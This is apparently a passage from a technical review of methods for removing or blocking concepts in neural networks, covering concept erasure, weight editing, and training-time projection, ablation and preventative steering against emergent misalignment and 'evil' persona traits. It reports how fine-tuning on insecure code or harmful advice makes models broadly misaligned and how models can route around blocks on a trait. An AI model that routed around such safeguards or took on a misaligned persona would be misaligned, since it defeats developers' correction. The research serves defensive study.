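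In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98, and the same rise in the factual score multiplied them by 19.02, where 1 would mean no effect. LEACE changed these figures to 0.88 and 7.68, and SPLICE changed them to 0.82 and 13.43. Both nearly eliminated the stereotype's effect, but SPLICE kept more of the factual information. SPLICE was less exact in Llama 2 7B, where the factual figure rose from 15.71 to 24.27.

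This advantage largely disappears if the model can adjust. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after any two projections that delete the same subspace. In the worked example, SPLICE produces $\frac{p - 0.6g}{0.64}\,(0.6, 1)$. This has the right covariance with profession, which helps a frozen reader, but it carries the same information as $p - 0.6g$. For training, the direction an intervention deletes therefore matters much more than how it rearranges the rest. The proof covers only a linear final layer, so it is only a guide for deep networks.

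He and colleagues modify the eraser to equalise the means only among cases with the same task label, so it removes information about the chest tube beyond what the diagnosis already implies. In the gender example, this would leave $(0.6p, p)$, with profession intact and gender predictable only from profession. On the radiographs, it raised the linear classifier's AUROC from LEACE's 0.731 to 0.865, while the tube remained about as detectable within each diagnosis (0.767 against 0.771). This version seems better when the task is strongly associated with the concept. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the advantage appeared only among the strongly associated pairs, and the average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

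Nonlinear erasure targets the information that linear methods leave behind. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions, so stronger removal also left less room for other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that erasing a concept perfectly may remove other information too. Better methods can reduce accidental damage, but no eraser can completely hide a concept while fully preserving a useful feature that is evidence of it.

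### Editing what a concept leads to

Researchers developed association editing mainly to correct finished models. An early example for image classifiers comes from Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. They adapted a method that could make an image generator draw trees wherever it would have drawn domes. The method treats a layer as a memory that maps an input vector, the key, to an output vector, the value. To change an association, it alters the weights so that an old key $k_*$ leads to a new value $v_*$. For a linear layer and a single key, the update is

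$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where $C$ records how other keys vary together. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as intended. Another key $k$ also changes its output, in proportion to $k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, so the edit spills over to keys that resemble the edited one and leaves unrelated keys alone.

Santurkar and colleagues used this to help a classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and edited a layer to produce the same output for the snowy road as for the ordinary one. The edit improved accuracy on several other kinds of vehicle, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help. On 246 test images containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, or three more mistakes.

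In another experiment, a classifier mistook household objects for iPods because of a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. Mapping the written word to a blank area corrected all the errors in a test of six images. Fine-tuning the later layers also corrected many of them, but could lower accuracy on real iPods or make the model associate the word with whatever object was in the training example.

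Besides changing a concept's associations, these edits can remove the concept from one part of a network while preserving it in another. Layers before the edit still represent snow, but later layers receive something closer to an ordinary road. If the replacement were perfect, those later layers could no longer learn anything that depended on the difference.

ROME (2022) applied single-key edits to facts in language models, such as which city a landmark is in. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) describes ROME as changing a weight matrix along one direction, based on the key for a single example. The edit changes what the model retrieves about the landmark without deleting its representation of the landmark.

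SALVE starts from a feature instead of an example. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before an image classifier's final layer, then used one of its directions to rescale the final weights:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from component $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the size of the feature's contribution to that component, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature instead. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes relatively unaffected. The model's prediction for an image containing both a church and a golf ball changed from "church" to "golf ball". Side effects were larger on a dataset with 100 classes, where more classes share features.

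The activations entering the final layer stay the same, so any new output trained on them can still use the "church" feature. An adapted version of ROME and ordinary steering suppressed the class about as well. Because very different mechanisms can suppress one class's prediction, doing so is weak evidence that an intervention removed the concept.

All these methods edit models after training, so they provide only indirect evidence about interventions during training. They show that an edit can change one way a model uses a concept without deleting the concept, but not that the change would survive further training or that the model could learn normally while the edit stayed in place.

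### Damage from many successive edits

A single edit may do little harm, but developers who correct a model regularly would make thousands, and the damage can then become severe. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026), three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. The outcome depended on the pairing. MEMIT, a method related to ROME, left a Mistral model at 24.3 per cent but a Qwen model at 60.5 per cent, while AlphaEdit left Qwen at 27.5 per cent. Yet by the usual measures of editing, every edit in all these runs still counted as successful and nearby facts seemed unaffected. One caveat is that the experiment estimated MEMIT's background statistics from fewer samples than the published method uses.

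Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the decline to a few dominant directions in each weight matrix, those along which the matrix amplifies its input most. They found that general abilities depend heavily on these directions and that repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting the directions during each edit substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. This suggests that much of the damage comes from edits interfering with directions the model uses for many tasks, and that facts can be changed without it.

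Other results support that reading, because the loss of general abilities depends heavily on the editing method. In *HiEdit* (2026), models edited with earlier methods declined sharply on most general tasks after 5,000 edits, while a method that learns which layers to change kept the model close to the original on most tasks after 10,000. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also found that older methods deteriorated as edits accumulated, and that updates that rotate the weights preserved abilities better. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), editing designed to match the result of making all changes at once kept language understanding and the size of the weights fairly stable over 10,000 edits. Methods that limited each edit based on earlier ones helped, but performance could still decline after thousands of edits.

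The size of the accumulated change depends on whether the edits share a direction. If each of 10,000 edits changes a matrix by 0.1 per cent of its size in an unrelated direction, the total change is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.1$, or 10 per cent. If all the edits are in the same direction, the total is 1,000 per cent, or ten times the size of the original matrix, even though each edit looks negligible individually.

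Training can also add many facts without direct weight edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on stories containing the new facts, in five successive batches. It found no loss on MMLU and only a modest decline on earlier batches, though five batches are a much milder test than thousands of separate edits.

### Cases where the distinction is hard to apply

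A moderation assistant must recognise toxic text but not write it. Removing the concept of toxicity would stop it recognising such text, and might also stop it noticing when its own reply was becoming toxic. An association edit looks more suitable, since it could weaken the link from toxicity to what the model writes and keep the link to its verdicts. However, a language model produces its verdicts and its other replies through the same output layer. The edit would therefore affect both unless the model represents "this input is toxic" differently from "write something toxic", or some layer distinguishes the two situations.

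Some concepts consist largely of their associations. If a model no longer connected "cat" with fur, whiskers, kittens or purring, it is hard to say what would remain of the concept. Changing one of these links edits an association, but changing them all would effectively remove the concept. Removing a concept can also affect neighbouring ones. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested methods for erasing "cat" from an image generator and used another model to check what the generator could still draw. After one method, Receler, recognition fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent for cats, 2 per cent for kittens and 27 per cent for tigers, but stayed at 100 per cent for hot-air balloons and houses. Kittens are cats, so losing them may be part of the intended removal, but the drop for tigers is damage that a check using only unrelated concepts would have missed.

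An association may also run through many layers. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), LEACE found information about negation in BERT at all four layers tested. Erasing it brought pairs of sentences that differed in negation about 3 per cent closer together at layers 3 and 6, 7 per cent at layer 9 and 10 per cent at layer 11, while random erasure had almost no effect. Changing one layer's weights could leave open other routes from negation to the answer.

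A model does not necessarily rely on a concept at every layer where the concept can be read. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, predictions changed only slightly for layers before the eighth and most at layer 11, even though probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. Developers who edit a concept at the layer where it is easiest to read could therefore choose a place where it has little effect. They would need to test the edit's effects at each layer, and again after training, because training can strengthen a route that mattered little before. Belrose and colleagues raise the same concern about removal. They propose building concept scrubbing into training, but leave open whether the model would then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

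## Blocking a concept while the model trains

Further training can reverse an edit to a finished model, so developers may prefer to block the concept at every training step. They can apply the block to the gradient or to the forward pass, and this choice largely determines what training can still change.

### What each operation stops

Suppose an activation has only two components, the first along the direction of an unwanted trait and the second for everything else, and its value is (2, 5). In ordinary training, the later layers receive (2, 5). Backpropagation, which calculates the gradient by working backwards from the loss, might then show that moving the activation along (3, 4) would reduce the loss fastest. Training then changes the earlier layers' weights to move the activation in that direction.

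Gradient projection deletes the trait part of this push, so the earlier layers receive (0, 4), while the later layers still receive (2, 5). For a single layer $h = Wx$, with $g$ again the gradient at $h$, the training step becomes

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\big(g - (g\cdot v)\,v\big)\,x^{\top}$$

For a fixed input, this step cannot change the layer's output along $v$. But the input changes as earlier layers train, and it may already contain some of the trait, which the layer can learn to use in new ways. The model can also express the trait along directions other than $v$.

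With projection ablation, the later layers receive (0, 5). The ablation also removes the trait part of the gradient during backpropagation, so the earlier layers get no signal about the trait either. Training can still use other directions, or rebuild the trait in layers after the ablation. Researchers normally remove the ablation before testing the model, so whatever the earlier layers still write along $v$ reaches the later layers again.

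Steering away subtracts a fixed amount of the direction. With a strength of 4, the later layers receive (−2, 5). The whole gradient still passes back, so training can raise the trait component to compensate. If the data fit best when the later layers receive a trait component of 6, ordinary training would raise it from 2 to 6. With steering, the model has to produce 10 for the later layers to receive 6, and when the steering stops, they receive all 10. Preventative steering adds the direction instead, so the model has less to learn.

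### Arithmetic in pirate speech

Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes the case against gradient projection. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to choose what a model learns from each training example.

Its illustration is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate these lessons, Goodfire gives every sparse-autoencoder feature $i$ a score:

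$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $f_{i,t}$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at that token. Training on the text would most change the features with large scores. These included features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with either.

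According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model "routes around the projection". Every answer in the data is in pirate speech, so a model that does its arithmetic in plain English still has a high loss on the pirate words. The gradient keeps pushing the model towards those words along the remaining directions, and eventually the model learns another way to produce them.

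Goodfire gives no measurements to support this claim, which covers only data that require the concept. Goodfire even lists concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects directions out of the forward pass during training, among the methods that inspired its own work. Goodfire's general principle is "not fighting backprop", and it reports that some ways of modifying the gradient have held up in its experiments so far.

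### Deleting and reversing the "evil" gradient

Grant and colleagues, two of whom work at Goodfire, tested the claim directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch (one pass through the data) and altered the gradient at every layer's output for every token. In some runs they deleted the gradient's component along the "evil" persona vector. In others they kept the component but forced its sign, so that training always pushed against the trait or always towards it. The table gives the trained models' scores for evil, out of 100.

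| Training data | Direction altered | Gradient unchanged | Component deleted | Forced against | Forced towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | "Evil" vector | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Evil answers | Random vector | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Normal answers | "Evil" vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Deleting the component barely changed how evil the model became, as Goodfire's claim would predict. But the model may not have needed to find a way around the deletion. Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between the "evil" vector and the direction in which training pushed the activations, and at the layer they used for steering it averaged only 0.0122 at the start of training. A component of that size makes up about 0.015 per cent of the push's squared length, so the loss can fall almost as fast without it.

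The large effect of reversing such a small component is more surprising. One likely reason is that the forced push continues at every layer and token, however far the activations have already moved. In an ordinary run, the push towards evil fades as the model learns the trait, and the cosine had reached −0.0041 by the end.

This also makes the method impractical. When Grant and colleagues forced the sign of the gradient's component along the "evil" axis for longer than one epoch, in either direction, the activations moved far along that axis and the model became incoherent. One such model produced a string of pronouns and prepositions when asked how it handled conflicts between groups. Forcing the component towards evil lowered coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 even within the first epoch. Goodfire suggests that developers might one day use examples of pirate speech to remove pirate speech. Forcing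 the gradient against a trait is a crude version of that idea, and these runs suggest that it would need a way to stop once the trait was gone.

### Blocking the weight updates

Developers can also apply the projection to the weight gradients, so that certain matrices cannot change their output along the chosen directions. Nadaf (2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, using a small set of directions instead of one.

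To find the directions, Nadaf had the model write a neutral answer and then read it twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected only the prompts' descriptions of the writer. Nadaf combined these differences across medicine, finance, sport and code to get up to four directions at each of three layers, and fixed the directions before any fine-tuning.

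Fine-tuning on bad advice made 26.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Blocking weight updates along the chosen directions left the rate at 26.6 per cent. The model still learned the narrow behaviour about as well, scoring 0.819 compared with 0.801 in the matching run without a block. Allowing updates only along those directions still made 11.5 per cent of answers misaligned. Updates along a handful of directions were therefore enough to cause some of the misalignment, but were not necessary for it.

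The result depends somewhat on which directions the block covers. Nadaf built another set of eight directions from the weight changes in models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. Keeping updates out of these directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.149 for random directions. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. The block also made the model worse at portraying a competent villain on request. Its score for this ability, on a similar scale, fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 when random directions were blocked.

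### Evidence that models route around a block

Nadaf summarises two methods that add a penalty to the loss. They give better evidence that a model can learn a blocked trait through different internal representations, which neither of these gradient experiments shows. The paper that introduced persona vectors tried penalising any change in the activations along a trait's direction. This failed because training led the model to represent the trait along other directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised a set of internal features associated with misalignment, but the misalignment returned in a second epoch, apparently through other features or layers.

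A penalty is easier to get around than a complete block in one respect, because the model can keep using a penalized direction if doing so lowers the task loss by more than the penalty adds. Penalties and projection also share a weakness, since both act only on a fixed list of directions. From these results alone, one might expect ablation in the forward pass to fail too.

### Ablating the activations

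Blocking a concept during training worked in Nadaf's experiments. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. When Nadaf projected the reckless-writer directions out of the activations throughout training, then removed the projection for testing, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so garbled text does not explain the result. The misalignment did not return in a second epoch.

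The projection also blocked the narrow lesson, which was to give reckless financial advice. The score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to zero, although Nadaf had required it to stay within five points. If the score before training was also near zero, none of the gain from training remained. This particular skill is not worth keeping, but the result means that the projection did not separate the narrow lesson from the broad one.

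It is unclear how serious this is for other kinds of learning. Nadaf measured the narrow skill on the same alignment scale as the misalignment, so any intervention that made the model's answers safer would automatically lower the measured skill. A model that Nadaf fine-tuned on harmless advice kept a perfect score under the same projection, but because the score measured alignment, it would have been high whether or not the model had learned anything. Nadaf notes that the projection might have removed the model's capacity to adopt any character, not just a reckless one.

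Another possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice while the projection was in place, then returned to careful answers when the test restored the missing directions. Testing it with the projection still on would help distinguish this from a failure to learn.

The random control also has a weakness, because random directions carry very little of a typical activation, whereas the model uses the reckless-writer directions heavily. Removing any heavily used directions might have had a similar effect. Nadaf did rule out one such explanation, that the effect came from removing part of the direction for the model's usual assistant character, which overlaps with the reckless-writer directions. Removing only the part of the reckless-writer directions that does not overlap still brought misalignment to zero.

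### Ablation with less damage to the narrow task

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, preserved more of what the model learned from the data. They used a rank-32 LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. During training, they ablated a "persona" direction, the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers, in a band of late layers. They then tested the model without the ablation.

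After ordinary training, 4.75 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.6 per cent after training with concept ablation and 4.4 per cent with a random direction ablated. Each test had about 800 answers, so concept ablation reduced the number of misaligned answers from 38 to 13. The model trained with concept ablation wrote insecure code 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.4 per cent for the model trained with random ablation. If the rate was near zero before training, concept ablation preserved about 77 per cent of the increase in insecure code seen with random ablation.

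That figure may be too favourable. Drake and Eberstadt found that 27.8 per cent of the model's coherent code was insecure in a run without ablation. If the three figures share a denominator, both ablations removed most of the narrow behaviour, and ablating the persona direction removed only a little more than ablating a random one. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Drake and Eberstadt also ablated the direction in a model that had already finished full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 22 per cent. Nadaf's appendix wrongly cites this fall as a result of their training-time ablation. The result shows that the finished model relied on the direction for about half of its misaligned answers, but not that blocking the direction during training would have prevented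 the model from learning them.

Nadaf also projected the reckless-writer directions out of a model after fine-tuning. This removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment, whereas the same projection during training had prevented all of it. The model may have acquired other ways of expressing the trait by the end of fine-tuning.

### Why steering away made misalignment worse

Steering away from the persona direction during training increased misalignment, the opposite of the effect of ablating it. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, which made about 24 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. In one run, subtracting the persona direction during training raised this from 24.0 to 37.8 per cent, and doubling the strength raised it to 51.2 per cent. Nadaf quotes the 51.2 per cent figure as a single-run result. Over three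 runs, the average rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent at the higher strength. Subtracting a random direction of the same size gave between 15.5 and 19.4 per cent, at or below the level of ordinary training.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the rise as compensation. The subtraction removes something that helps the model fit the data, so training makes the model produce more of it, and the excess remains when the steering stops. The same thing happened in the worked example, where the model learned to produce a trait component of 10 to deliver 6. The random direction had no such effect, presumably because fitting the data did not require any particular amount of it.

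They also conclude more broadly that removing a direction works for data whose harm is hidden, such as insecure code, but can backfire for openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Their experiments can't establish this, because they ablated the direction in one case and steered away from it in the other. The two cases also differed in model size and fine-tuning method.

Nadaf instead attributes the difference to the operation. Ablation holds the trait component at zero, while steering away pushes it below zero but lets training counteract the shift. Part of Nadaf's argument rests on the misread result for the finished medical model. But Nadaf's main experiment supports it, since ablation prevented the broad misalignment even though risky financial advice is also openly harmful. This seems the better explanation for now, though ablating the direction during full fine-tuning on bad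 medical advice would be a more decisive test.

### When the data allow another solution

These results bear on the dilemma that a block weak enough for useful learning to get around may also let the unwanted trait through. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who helped develop concept ablation fine-tuning, replies that training tends to take the easiest path to a lower loss. If the data allow a solution the developers would be happy with, the block therefore only has to be harder to get around than that solution is to learn. It has to withstand every workaround training can find only when breaking it is the only way to do well on the data.

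To illustrate the difference with made-up losses, suppose a model can fit examples of insecure code by becoming generally malicious, for a loss of 1.00, or by learning only to write insecure code, for a loss of 1.02. If the usual "malice" direction is blocked, becoming malicious without it gives a loss of 1.05. Training then favours the narrow solution, and the loss is only 0.02 higher than it would be without the block. In the pirate example, rebuilding pirate speech along new directions might also give a loss of 1.05, but answering in plain English gives 2.00, so training will rebuild the pirate speech.

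This would explain why deleting the "evil" gradient had so little effect in Grant and colleagues' experiment, since any solution that fit their data would produce evil answers. It may also explain why Nadaf's projection kept the model from learning the narrow task of giving reckless financial advice, which may itself require the concept of a reckless adviser.

There is good evidence that a model can learn to write insecure code without using the persona. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on the same examples without a block. About 11 per cent of its code was insecure at the end of training, but only 0.34 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 3.41 per cent for the LoRA version. Increasing the LoRA's capacity by raising its rank from 1 to 64 also reduced broad misalignment, from 10.4 to 1.3 per cent, while insecure code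 became more common. Low-rank training may use the persona because it lacks the capacity to learn a separate solution.

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how much the training loss would change if they pushed the activations along the persona direction. Before training, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so moving towards the persona lowered the loss. It was also −0.37 on secure code, which means that much of the benefit had nothing to do with the vulnerabilities. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope had shrunk to about −0.004, and the model no longer needed the persona to fit the data. After full fine-tuning on openly harmful advice, the slopes were still much larger:

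| Training data | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

A measurement like this could help developers judge in advance whether a block is likely to interfere with the wanted task. It would need much more testing first, because the table covers only four datasets and one family of models, with one training run per model.

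Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to steer a model towards an alternative solution. It finds candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. A person then chooses the directions that look related to the unwanted behaviour, and the method projects them out of the activations during fine-tuning. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

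The choice of directions was critical for learning. Nadaf reports that ablating the leading principal components without the human selection step also removed the misalignment, but destroyed performance on the intended task. Nadaf also reports that, in the same work, a much simpler remedy reduced misalignment just as well: adding 100 harmless examples to the training data. Ablating selected directions is therefore mainly useful when developers can't change the data.

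Blocking even a well-chosen direction may stop working, because what a direction represents can change as the model trains. Developers could find the direction again every hundred steps or so and update the block to match. Nanda expects this to make blocking more effective, but it worries him more than a fixed block does. Each update would block the model's latest way of representing the concept, and training might end with a representation that no simple probe can detect.

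## Supplying the unwanted concept during training

When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a misaligned persona during training, the model compensated by producing more of it, and the excess remained after the steering stopped. Preventative steering uses this compensation in reverse by adding the unwanted trait's direction to the activations during training, so that training puts less pressure on the model to produce the trait itself. Developers then stop adding the direction when the model is in use.

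Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, because adding an "evil" vector during training makes the model more resilient to evil data. According to Anthropic, the vector already supplies the personality change that would help the model fit the data, which relieves the pressure on the model to make that change itself.

### How an added direction prevents learning

In the earlier example, an activation has a trait component of 2, and the later layers fit the data best when they receive 6. Ordinary training raises the model's own component from 2 to 6. If developers add 4 throughout training, the later layers receive 6 from the start, so the model's own component stays at 2 and is still 2 when the steering stops. If developers add 7 instead, the later layers receive 9, so training lowers the model's own component to −1, and the trait ends up weaker than it was before training.

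In this example, the model's own component always ends at 6 minus the steering strength, wherever it started, so preventative steering should also reduce a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern when they trained a model on evil answers until it scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, then continued on the same data with preventative steering at strength 2. The score fell to about 30. An ordinary model that went through the same steered training ended at 33.3. They repeated the comparison at other strengths, and the drop in the first model's evil score was always within 2.8 points of the rise that steering prevented in the second.

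### The gradient turns against the trait

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect on the gradient before training. Adding the "evil" vector at strength 2 changed the cosine between that vector and training's push on the activations from 0.0122 to −0.0214, so training would push the activations away from evil instead of towards it.

Training with a random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the evil score intact, and training with a vector for flattery left 95 per cent. The effect therefore depends on which direction the developers add, not just on disturbing the model. Training also pushes against a random vector, but it would not otherwise have pushed the model along that direction, so there is no push to reverse.

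The push away from evil weakened as the model adapted, and the cosine went from about −0.023 to −0.004 by the end of training. At that point, without the vector, the model's activations on the evil training texts were 7.0 units lower along the "evil" direction than the original model's. Ordinary training had raised these activations by 5.7 units.

The vaccine analogy may have a limit, because the protection seems to depend on the vector being present. When Grant and colleagues measured the gradient on the steered model without the vector, the cosine had risen from 0.0122 at the start of training to 0.0308 at the end. If training continued on the same data without the vector, a larger share of the push would be towards evil than at the start. They did not run that training, but if the protection does depend on the vector, preventative steering probably does little to stop a model from relearning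 the trait later.

A single trait component also does not fully explain the results. The steered model's activations were lower along the "evil" direction than the original model's, yet it scored 33.3 for evil and the original scored zero. It must have learned to be evil partly in some other way. Deleting the trait component of the gradient during steering also weakened the defence but did not eliminate it. At most about 8 per cent of the squared change that steering made to the gradient was along the "evil" vector. The rest was in other directions, which might be how steering interferes with learning unrelated to evil.

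### Why the defence improves as the loss rises

The gradient and the loss are closely connected. Steering adds $a\,v$ to the activation at every token $t$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dL}{da} = \sum_t g_t \cdot v$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at that activation. If training is pushing towards the trait, the right-hand side is negative, and a slightly stronger vector lowers the loss. The loss is lowest where the push disappears. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for, so the loss rises and training pushes back.

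If the loss in the worked example is half the squared difference between 6 and what the later layers receive, then before training it is 8 with no steering, 0 at strength 4 and 12.5 at strength 9. But the model's own trait component after training keeps falling as the strength increases, from 6 to 2 to −3. A vector that makes the data harder to fit can therefore defend better than one that makes it easy to fit.

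Grant and colleagues measured the lowest loss at a steering strength of 0.75, and the gradient changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. At strength 2, the average loss per token was 3.968, compared with 3.703 without steering. But the evil score after training kept falling as the strength increased, from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

At these strengths, oversupply seems to explain the results better than the popular view that the vector "explains away" the evil in the data and so leaves less for the weights to learn. Oversupply accounts for both the rising loss and the push away from the trait. If the popular view were the full explanation, the defence should work best where the vector lowers the loss most, but it kept improving long after the loss had started to rise. A random vector raised the loss almost as much, to 3.938, and gave almost no protection.

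Explaining away could still be part of the answer, because the measured loss is an average over all the words of a reply. The vector might make the cruel phrases easier to predict and the ordinary words around them harder. Grant and colleagues leave this open.

Supplying too much of the concept can also damage the model. At strength 2, the activations moved a few units along the direction and then settled. At strength 100, they moved hundreds of units, and the trained model produced gibberish.

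### Learning new facts

To measure how much preventative steering impairs learning, "Persona Vectors" fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Each fact appeared in 20 question-and-answer conversations, and the model was then asked about it in new words.

Training of this kind can make a model more likely to hallucinate, or make things up. To the model, a new true fact resembles an invention, because its earlier training supports neither. It can learn the particular facts or become generally more likely to state things it is unsure of. The researchers added the "hallucination" vector during training to discourage the second outcome. For comparison, they trained a model normally and subtracted the vector when using it. They set the strength of each method so that hallucination returned to its level before the training.

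| | Accuracy on new facts | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | – |
| Ordinary training | 93% | 100% |
| Preventative steering | 79% | 84% |
| Inference-time steering | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary training added 87 points and training with preventative steering added 73, a retained gain of 84 per cent. With preventative steering, the model learned about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts. Inference-time steering caused a much larger loss, reducing the gain to 31 points.

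The two losses may have different causes. Inference-time steering doesn't change the trained weights, so the model presumably still had the missing facts stored, and the steering kept it from stating them. Part of the loss from preventative steering may be similar, because a model that has become more cautious may not state facts it has learned. The accuracy score doesn't distinguish these facts from ones the model never learned.

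Preventative steering worked much less well against hallucination in other experiments. Grant and colleagues trained the same model on invented answers, and steering at strength 9 reduced its hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. They steered one layer, whereas the fact-learning study steered every layer. The data also differed, which probably matters because learning to imitate invented answers requires a model to invent, while learning true facts does not. Preventative steering therefore looks most promising when a model can learn the material without picking up the trait, as with the new facts.

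### Capital letters in evil answers

The capital-letters test showed that preventative steering can suppress a harmless habit along with the trait. Grant and colleagues chose a steering strength that preserved about half of the capitals, so results across the full range of strengths are more informative. The results in the table come from a second set of questions, so they differ slightly from the numbers given earlier. For inoculation prompting, they drew a prompt at random from a small set for each training example, and smaller sets gave a stronger defence.

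| Defence | Evil score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation, 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
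| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Steering at strength 1 prevented about a third of the evil and almost none of the capitals. Between strengths 1.5 and 2.5, however, the evil score fell by 24 points and the share of capitals fell by 59. No strength prevented most of the evil without a substantial loss of capitals. Steering was still somewhat more selective than inoculation prompting on this model. When both models had an evil score of about 61, the steered model wrote 96.5 per cent of its letters in capitals and the inoculated model wrote 82.2 per cent.

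The damage was much smaller when Grant and colleagues repeated the test on three other models, choosing the strength of each defence separately. Each cell below gives the evil score followed by the share of capital letters.

| Model | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1 / 100% | 42.0 / 98% | 8.7 / 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.1 / 100% | 67.6 / 93% | 69.8 / 87% |
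| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4 / 100% | 49.1 / 97% | 2.5 / 83% |

Steering roughly halved the evil score of Llama-3.1-8B with almost no loss of the habit of writing in capitals, so the method does not always cause the heavy loss seen in Qwen2.5-7B. If a developer mainly wants to prevent evil, inoculation prompting looks better on Llama and Qwen3-4B, because it prevented nearly all of the evil and the models still learned most of the habit.

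The effect on harmless habits also depends on which trait is unwanted. In another test, Grant and colleagues treated writing in capital letters as the unwanted trait and answering in Spanish as the harmless habit. With steering at strength 1, the judge scored the model at 0.3 out of 100 for capitals and 95.1 for Spanish. Inoculation prompting blocked both. But when the unwanted trait was pirate speech and capitals were the harmless habit, steering at strength 1.5 blocked the capitals almost completely as well. Developers can't yet assume from the names of two behaviours that a model will still learn one when a defence blocks the other. To find out, they need to include a harmless habit in the data, as Grant and colleagues did, and check whether the model still learns it.

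### MMLU scores and clean data

Performance appears to drop much less on general benchmarks. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* steered three models against flattery and hallucination. Changing the steering strength from 0 to 3 never moved a model's MMLU score by more than 2.1 points, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly.

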